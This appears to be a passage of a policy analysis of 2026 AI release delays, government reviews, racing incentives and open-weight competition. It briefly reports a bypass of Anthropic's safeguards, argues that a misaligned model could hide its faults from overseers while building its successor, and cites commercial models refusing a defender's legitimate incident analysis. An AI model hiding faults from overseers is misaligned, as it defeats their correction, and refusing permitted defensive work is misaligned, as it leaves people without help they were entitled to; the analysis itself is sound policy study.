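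During that time Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the product programmers got back was slightly less useful than before. A count of days does not include this loss of usefulness.

Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations in the weeks before the launch, but this did not prevent a later order. The company has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to score such bypasses. One criterion is how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what other tools already allow. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon method is right, that method would have scored low. An agreed scale could make government action easier to predict if the government also accepted it.

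### The restricted first release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The stated reason was security, and the model's largest gains were in cyber skills.

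OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government, but kept the model out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the strongest version, Sol, had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI chose a phased release partly because such tests cannot cover every way of using a model. It also objected to making this kind of government process the "long-term default".

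CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied it, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest with the companies. That may be true in a strict legal sense, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight, which gave it a strong reason to comply with the request.

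The request may have added less than 13 days. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human attacks on its safeguards before the general launch. If OpenAI would have waited for those tests anyway, the government's review happened at the same time and added little or no delay. If it would have launched on 26 June and tested afterwards, the request added the full 13 days. OpenAI complained that it did not prefer a staggered release, which suggests that the request caused some delay.

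It is also unclear what the time achieved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Nextgov could not establish whether any of these changes affected the models themselves, according to its article *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). The changes might have been important new safeguards or small adjustments to the terms of access.

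Neither case is a good guide to what a predictable review would do. Anthropic had very little warning. Mowshowitz reports that officials called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the bypass before they imposed the controls. But the company could not have planned for an order that came after the release, and it learned the grounds only in outline. OpenAI received its request before the launch, but the framework for such reviews did not yet exist, so nobody could say in advance how long the review would last or what would end it. With a known starting date and published criteria, both companies could have run the review during their own tests.

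A routine review could also be slower than these two. In June and July officials gave each model their close attention, and the companies sent senior people to Washington. If four developers submitted models in the same month to a centre that could test two, two would have to wait. The wait could easily be longer than the test. A fixed time limit on the review would prevent this only if the developer could launch when the limit ran out.

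### Isolating the effect of a rule

Comparing release dates before and after a new law is an unreliable way to estimate how much time assessment adds. Between 2023 and 2026, models became more dangerous, competition increased and testing tools improved, and any of these changes could affect how long a release takes.

A better comparison for the EU's rules on frontier models would use two groups of models from the same companies, one above the AI Act's compute threshold and one below it. A researcher would count the days between each model's American and European launches, then check how the average gap in each group changed after enforcement began in August 2026. Privacy and competition law apply to both groups, so changes in those laws should affect both gaps.

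In an invented example, the gap rises from 5 days to 14 for large models and from 4 to 7 for small ones. The increases are 9 days and 3 days, so the estimated effect of the frontier rules is the difference, 6 days. The researcher should compare text models with text models, because large models are more likely to have voice or video features that raise separate privacy problems. Only a few large models are released each year, so one unusual launch could completely change the result.

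This method misses a delay that affects every region. If a company finishes its European paperwork before it launches anywhere, the gap between regions is zero, even if the paperwork delayed the release everywhere by three weeks. The most useful evidence is therefore inside the company, namely the date on which everything except the assessment was ready and the date of release. An embedded evaluator or an auditor could record both without revealing trade secrets. The company should write down its planned release date before the tests begin, because otherwise it could later blame the regulator for almost any delay.

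Estimating how much time the American review window adds would require the same records. Because the government keeps its test and threshold secret, outsiders cannot tell which models qualify for review.

### Internal use while release waits

A developer can usually keep using a model internally while its public release is delayed. The government's request did not stop OpenAI's staff from working with GPT-5.6 during the 13 days that most customers waited for it. The order against Anthropic, however, also cut off the company's foreign employees.

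METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls on developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and test for dangerous ones earlier, because internal use also carries risks. Delaney and colleagues recommend that whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a risk report explaining why that use is safe.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that delaying only the public release can make the world less safe. The most serious danger, in this view, is a badly aligned model that helps build its successor. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be able to hide its faults, or its makers may depend on it too much to stop. The public, outside researchers and most of the government know only the older models, so they are slow to notice the problem. A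 long delay also leaves the most powerful tools with one company.

METR estimated that AI was roughly doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. At that pace, a company could make as much progress during the 86 days of the slowest schedule above as it would in about 172 days without AI. During the 30-day schedule, it could make about 60 days' worth. The company would make this progress whether or not it released the model, but delaying the release would leave outsiders further behind what the company is using.

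The strongest objection to early release concerns misuse. Criminals cannot use a model that the company keeps to itself, and Mozilla's repairs to Firefox with Mythos Preview show that defenders can make good use of the delay. AI Futures Notes accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that early release speeds up the whole field by letting rivals use the model for their own research. It still tentatively concludes that the best choice was to release Mythos soon after training.

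That conclusion seems too strong for a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The argument is much more persuasive for models whose main danger is speeding up AI research, because a company that keeps such a model internal can still use it for that research. For these models, AI Futures Notes favors public release before any use in the company's own AI research, the reverse of the usual order.

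### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period on research use would address part of this problem. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's 14-day trial is voluntary. The trial covers research that expands AI capabilities (Radar Digital, *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit*, 2026), and the company could lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

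This kind of wait doesn't have to delay the release of the model it applies to. The 14 days fit within a 30-day assessment, and customers could get the model before the company's own researchers did. The wait does delay the next model, but by less than the full waiting period, because researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime.

If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days delays research by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The table shows this delay for two values of *s*, assuming that the speed-up would have started on the first day.

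| Waiting period | New model makes research 1.5 times as fast | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Under these assumptions, Anthropic's trial would therefore slow its next model by about a week at most, so it is better understood as time for checking the new model than as a serious delay to progress. A 90-day wait would have a real effect on a company that produced a new generation every six months, and the effect would grow as models became more useful for research.

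A fixed period is easy to plan for and fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare two dates. It also keeps a company from shortening its tests to gain a few days, since it would have to wait anyway. But the period is the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one, and waiting produces no evidence by itself. A company could comply with a 90-day rule without running any tests.

According to Johnson, Amodei has also suggested blocking the training or release of new models until the matching safeguards exist. He prefers this kind of conditional hold to limiting the computing power available for research, because a developer can end the hold sooner by building safer technology. He suggested that Congress could let the federal testing centre decide when a pause is needed. The length of a conditional hold is harder to predict than that of a fixed one, and somebody has to judge when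 the safeguards are good enough. Unless the law set clear standards for ending the hold, developers would again have to wait for an outsider and face legal uncertainty, which a fixed period avoids.

Either kind of rule would need a precise starting point, because developers produce many intermediate versions of a model and researchers may begin using one long before the company calls it finished. If the 14 days began with the first usable version, most of them could pass before the model reached its full ability. If they began with the final version, staff might already have spent months using earlier versions for research. An inspector would need records of which versions the company used for research and when, and a test for whether a model is powerful enough for the rule to apply.

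## Judging who gains and who loses in competition

A delay hurts a developer more if a rival can take its customers in the meantime. Whether that happens depends on what the rival does, which developers the rules cover and how buyers respond.

### Two firms and a test

Two firms, A and B, are each about to release a model, and each can test it properly or skip the tests. If both test, each earns a profit of 8. If both skip, each earns 5, because accidents put customers off both products. If only one skips, it launches earlier and earns 10, while the firm that tested earns 3.

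If B tests, A earns 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. If B skips, A earns 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. A earns 2 more by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both skip and earn 5 each, although each would earn 8 if both tested.

A penalty of 3 for skipping tests makes testing the better choice. A lone skipper now earns 7, less than the 8 it would get by testing, and if both skip, each earns 2. The expected penalty only has to exceed 2, so if the regulator catches half of those who skip, the fine has to be above 4.

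| Situation | Both test (A, B) | Only B skips (A, B) | Only A skips (A, B) | Both skip (A, B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8, 8 | 3, 10 | 10, 3 | 5, 5 | Both skip |
| Penalty of 3 for either firm | 8, 8 | 3, 7 | 7, 3 | 2, 2 | Both test |
| Buyers move 3 from a lone skipper to the tester | 8, 8 | 6, 7 | 7, 6 | 5, 5 | Both test |
| Penalty of 3 for A only | 8, 8 | 3, 10 | 7, 3 | 2, 5 | A tests, B skips |

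Buyers who value safety can have the same effect as a fine, but only if they know which developers tested. If half of them can't tell, their effect falls from 3 to 1.5, and developers again gain by skipping the tests. A system card that outsiders can check therefore helps a careful developer compete.

If the penalty covers only A, A still tests but earns 3, while B earns 10. With no rule, A would earn 5. A would gladly accept a rule that covered both firms, but it has good reason to lobby against this one. The EU's rules partly avoid this problem because they apply to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based.

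The profits in the table leave out harm to everyone else. A rule that lowers both firms' profits could still be worth having.

### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

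Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ for each unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

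When µ and the enmity *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

If the two teams in the race know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

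The winner of this race takes everything, whereas in the commercial market several AI companies sell similar models at once and a customer can switch next month. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers lowering the stakes by having firms promise in advance to share any enormous profits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts every team equally, but in *To regulate or not* (2019) the risk falls on the unsafe developer, which gives it a reason to be careful even without a rule.

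*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. Advancing the technology raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. While the risk is small, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large enough, each would rather stop, provided that the other stops too. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, but if they find out too slowly, they may keep racing until the disaster happens.

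Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop has little reason to stop first. When trust is low enough, the race always ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster news of what the rival is doing can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

The two models seem to disagree about information because they concern different facts. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how close their rivals are, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has stopped. Together, the models suggest that an outside evaluator should confirm that a company has paused without revealing how strong its unreleased model is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so its result applies better to pauses in training than to tests before release.

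Researchers also disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. The disagreement depends largely on whether one side's restraint changes what its rival does. If the rival will race anyway, one side can prevent only part of the danger by stopping.

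### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers take this problem seriously enough to address it in their frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in a footnote.

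A reasonable argument for such a clause is that strict filters on a model prevent less harm if criminals can already use a rival's model with the same abilities. The clause could also discourage the rival from skipping tests. Suppose the profits in the example are quarterly and A will copy B as soon as it notices that B has skipped. Over a year, B earns 32 if both firms test throughout. If A takes two quarters to notice, B earns 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 30 by skipping, which is less than it would earn by testing. If A takes three quarters, B earns more by skipping, with a total of 35.

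However, a rival that is careless or badly informed won't respond to this threat. The company also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, while under pressure to keep up.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it eased its safety restrictions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company's earlier policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

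Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise because of what rivals might do, so the change is not evidence that any particular rival had forced it to.

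Its new commitments depend on the competition. The strongest commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed to do so |
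| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No specific commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

In the example's terms, Anthropic promises to test when its rival tests or when it has no close rival. It promises much less when the rival skips testing, which is when commercial pressure is strongest. The commitment in the second row also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company can keep it from applying.

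The old pledge also had a weakness, which is that a company might break it under pressure. A company that expects to do so may do better to say so early, so that regulators and customers can stop relying on the pledge. Anthropic still chose to hold back Mythos Preview less than two months after the change.

### The race to the top and its critics

Anthropic's strategy relies on the idea that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. Amodei says this could happen if other companies adopt published safety techniques, if responsible practices attract the best staff, or if detailed risk reports improve public oversight. He acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

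There is some evidence that practices spread. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The White House Accord called for outside evaluators after Anthropic had promised to admit them, but the companies signed it with the president, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Weaker practices can spread in the same way. After a company known for safety drops its pledge to pause, its rivals will find it harder to justify such a pledge to investors.

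*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and should not set the pace. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that slowing the frontier protects the companies already there from new competitors.

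The moat argument holds for some rules but not others. A limit on how fast every company may improve its models would keep the leader in front, while a limit on only the most capable models would let the others catch up. An assessment rule could do either, depending on whether a newcomer can afford to comply. Critics and supporters should therefore judge a proposal by which companies it would slow, whatever its author's motives.

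### Did rivals follow or exploit the delays of 2026?

When a developer delays a release, a rival follows if it slows down too, and exploits the delay if it speeds up or uses the extra time to win customers. The record for 2026 contains little clear evidence of either.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month without a similar restriction. However, nobody has shown that OpenAI moved the launch forward or that GPT-5.5 posed the same cyber risk as Mythos Preview. In June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so it could not use its newest model to take full advantage of Anthropic's Fable 5 being offline that month.

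*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes the frontier as looking "sort of paused" by August, although there was no formal agreement. The companies may have been responding to each other, but a slowdown could also be explained by the serious break-ins by their own models that they had just learned about, or by the White House's plan to vet new models.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra gave competitors a clearer opening. OpenAI had planned that launch for October, and on 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to developers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra, and that it cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI released its next flagship about three weeks later. Moonshot probably gained some customers in between,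 but it could hardly have built a model of that size in response to a cancellation only a month earlier.

It is too early to judge the response to Anthropic's training delay of 30 November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's current models stay on sale, so rivals gain no immediate advantage. Any advantage would appear in 2027, when the delayed model would otherwise have been ready. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. But agreeing in public is easy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had already welcomed Amodei's September essay.

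Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether any other company will slow down. Good evidence of this would be a rival postponing its own training run or adopting a waiting period for research use. If a rival instead brought a launch forward after 30 November, leaving less time for tests, that would suggest the opposite. Judging either case would require knowing the companies' original planned dates, which they rarely publish.

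### Smaller firms

Much of the cost of an assessment is fixed. One CAISI evaluation costs roughly $650,000, so testing each of the four risks in the EU Code would cost $2.6 million. That is 26% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $10 million, and 0.026% for one with $10 billion.

The comparison exaggerates the burden on a start-up that trains its own frontier model. If training costs $100 million, the tests add 2.6%. Waiting can cost more than testing. A start-up that spends $2 million a month on salaries and rent would spend about $5.7 million during the 86 days of the slowest schedule described earlier. A large company has these costs too, but it can keep selling its older models and can book scarce evaluators long in advance.

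The EU Code lets smaller companies report in less detail and ask the AI Office for support with parts of the work, but they still have to judge the risks acceptable before release. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens and suggests that one analysis could cover a whole category of models, which would save money for companies of any size.

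Easing requirements for small firms carries a risk, because a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue. Reducing these firms' paperwork is safer than reducing their tests for dangerous abilities. Governments could also pay for shared tests, so that each newcomer does not have to design its own.

Most small firms never train a frontier model. The company behind the invented companion chatbot rents one. It gains if the frontier developer has already tested the model for weapons and cyberattack risks and publishes useful results, but it loses if a review delays the model it planned to build on. A larger competitor that trains its own models could adjust its plans sooner because it would know about the delay first.

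### Incumbents who help write the rules

Regulators need advice from frontier developers because few other people know how the tests work. That gives established companies a chance to shape the rules in their own favour. Siegler reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to set standards and test frontier models, and that other AI leaders endorsed it. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. It does not consider the draft clearly better than passing nothing, because the bill would have overridden so much state law.

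Industry influence can make rules looser as well as stricter. During the drafting of the EU Code, industry lobbied for looser access terms for outside evaluators. Large companies may want rules demanding enough to deter newcomers but that barely change their own practices.

The revenue thresholds in the American laws place the heaviest duties on incumbents, which counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. A requirement for embedded evaluators would be a better test. Only a few companies could comply if every developer had to fund evaluators on the scale that Anthropic and Accenture plan, but a newcomer could manage if the law required the same access and let a small team do the job.

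Someone reviewing a draft rule could ask whether its authors already do what it requires, what it would cost a company a hundredth of their size, and whether newcomers had a say. They could also ask who would choose the evaluators and whether the rule would cancel stricter rules elsewhere. These questions can help improve the rule, but they don't settle whether to have one, because an author that benefits from a rule may still be right about the danger.

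### Customers without early access

Staged release gives customers with early access an advantage over the others. Suppose two companies sell accounting software, and only one gets a new model 24 weeks before general release. If the model makes that company's engineers 20% more productive, the company gains almost five extra weeks of work. It can also repair security flaws while its competitor's product is still exposed. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox show how valuable early access can be for security.

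Developers tend to choose early-access partners that are large and already known to them, and sometimes the government narrows the choice. The Commerce Department first cleared Mythos 5 in June for about 100 American organisations, so their foreign competitors had to wait, however careful they were. A developer can reduce this unfairness by publishing its selection criteria, giving early access to maintainers of widely used free software, and limiting early use to security work.

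A developer also has commercial reasons to restrict access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists subscription revenue, dependent users, usage data and control over products built on the model. These benefits remain even if the restriction does nothing for security, so a company may restrict more than is good for society. It may instead restrict too little, releasing its weights to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard while others suffer the harm from misuse.

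### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey's paper examines whether a restriction delays attackers more than defenders. Restricting a model only holds back people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. A government or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model, but a small hospital usually can't.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The comparison divides users into three groups. Sophisticated attackers look for substitutes and can strip the safeguards from open weights. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include many separate organisations and software maintainers.

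In the paper's model, each group affected by a restriction waits a random time for an adequate substitute, which arrives at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ years. In the illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute.

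If everyone could use the model immediately, access after one year would rise by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 points for the defenders. Release would therefore help the defenders more, if the model is equally useful to both groups. But opportunistic attackers have almost no substitute for the model, so they would gain nearly its full benefit. A fair comparison has to include their gain and the permanent loss of control over open weights.

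The model also gives the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate µ (here a speed, not the range of capability in the race model), attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

µ/(µ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(µ + λ)τ))

With the baseline values of 2.5 for µ and 0.95 for λ, a head start has about an 18% chance of success if it lasts 30 days, 58% if it lasts 24 weeks and 70% if it lasts a year. Even an endless head start would succeed only 72% of the time. If defenders are slow (µ = 0.5) and attackers are quick (λ = 4), a full year gives a chance of only 11%. A head start therefore helps little if partners cannot install repairs quickly.

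Commey then ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them. He had no measurements of how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes, so a developer cannot use the model to choose a policy, but can use it as a list of what to find out.

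The break-in at Hugging Face shows why defenders' access to AI models matters. When the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own computers. Safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered a defender in this case, though one case can't show how often this happens.

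### How much of a lead does a delay use up?

Open-weight developers are the rivals most likely to gain from a delay, because their customers can keep a model whatever a regulator later decides. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures their lag behind closed models by taking the best open-weight model's score and counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

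If a closed developer delays its release by 30 days while open-weight developers keep up their pace and face no review of their own, the delay uses up 32% of a 93-day lead (30 ÷ 93). That share depends heavily on how the lead is measured. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests, which are harder to train for.

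| Estimate of the lead | Days | Share used by a 30-day delay | Share used by an 86-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 | 47% | More than all of it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 | 32% | 92% |
| Epoch AI's average for 2026 | About 122 | 25% | 70% |
| Amazon Ergo on 3 December | 177 | 17% | 49% |
| Private tests, middle of the range | About 274 | 11% | 31% |

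Kimi's gap grew from 64 to 93 days because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. It will shrink again when one is released, so a gap measured on a single date can be misleading.

The calculation probably overstates the loss in some ways. Followers often learn from a leader's released model, for example by training on its answers, and they cannot do that until it is released. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A delayed release does not stop research on the next model. If every model comes out 30 days later than it would have, the public lead is 30 days shorter each time, but it does not keep shrinking with each release. A delay to training, however, can hold up every later model.

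Followers can also face review, under China's security assessment and the EU's rules. But open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the American framework, so their developers would avoid a review that closed developers may face. A customer that wants the strongest model may wait a month for it, but one that cares mainly about price already has alternatives. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price.

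### What drugs and medical devices can teach

For decades, makers of drugs and medical devices have needed approval before selling them, so economists can measure how this requirement affected competition. After years of trials, a new drug goes to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which aims to review it in ten months, or six if it has priority status.

Requiring approval can reduce the number of new products. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied a 1962 law that required American drug makers to prove their products worked. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to 16, and he attributed most of the fall to the law. Later researchers questioned how much of the fall the law had caused, because new drugs also became rarer in other countries. Some of the missing drugs may not have worked.

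*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that FDA rules severely reduced the research productivity of small drug companies. Large companies suffered less and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. This finding is the best historical support for the worry that safety rules can protect incumbents.

Being first can also be a disadvantage. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first company to bring out a new type of high-risk medical device with those that followed. The pioneer's approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer, and Stern estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. For drugs, by contrast, earlier studies had found that regulators tended to approve early entrants faster.

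The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay in approving medical devices, but approval became meaningfully faster after the FDA published objective guidelines. This suggests that a secret threshold, like the one under Executive Order 14409, especially disadvantages the first company to reach it. Publishing the general criteria while keeping dangerous test questions secret could shorten the wait without making the test easier.

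American device makers can also get many lower-risk devices cleared by showing only that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, including a competitor's. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" route normally works only with a developer's own earlier models, because the developer has to know the reference model well. Newcomers have no earlier models, so the route mainly helps established developers.

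The comparison between drug approval and AI release fails in several ways. A patent can protect a drug maker for years after a slow approval, whereas an AI developer may have only three months before an open-weight rival catches up. A delay of 7.2 months would be more than twice the lag of Kimi, an open-weight model. The FDA can also keep an unapproved drug out of pharmacies much more easily than any regulator can stop people from downloading a model. Developers also update AI models every few weeks, whereas an approved drug stays the same.

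Most AI rules are also much lighter than drug approval, since developers outside China can usually release a model without permission. The fall in new drugs after 1962 is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a 30-day review, though it would be more relevant to a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act.
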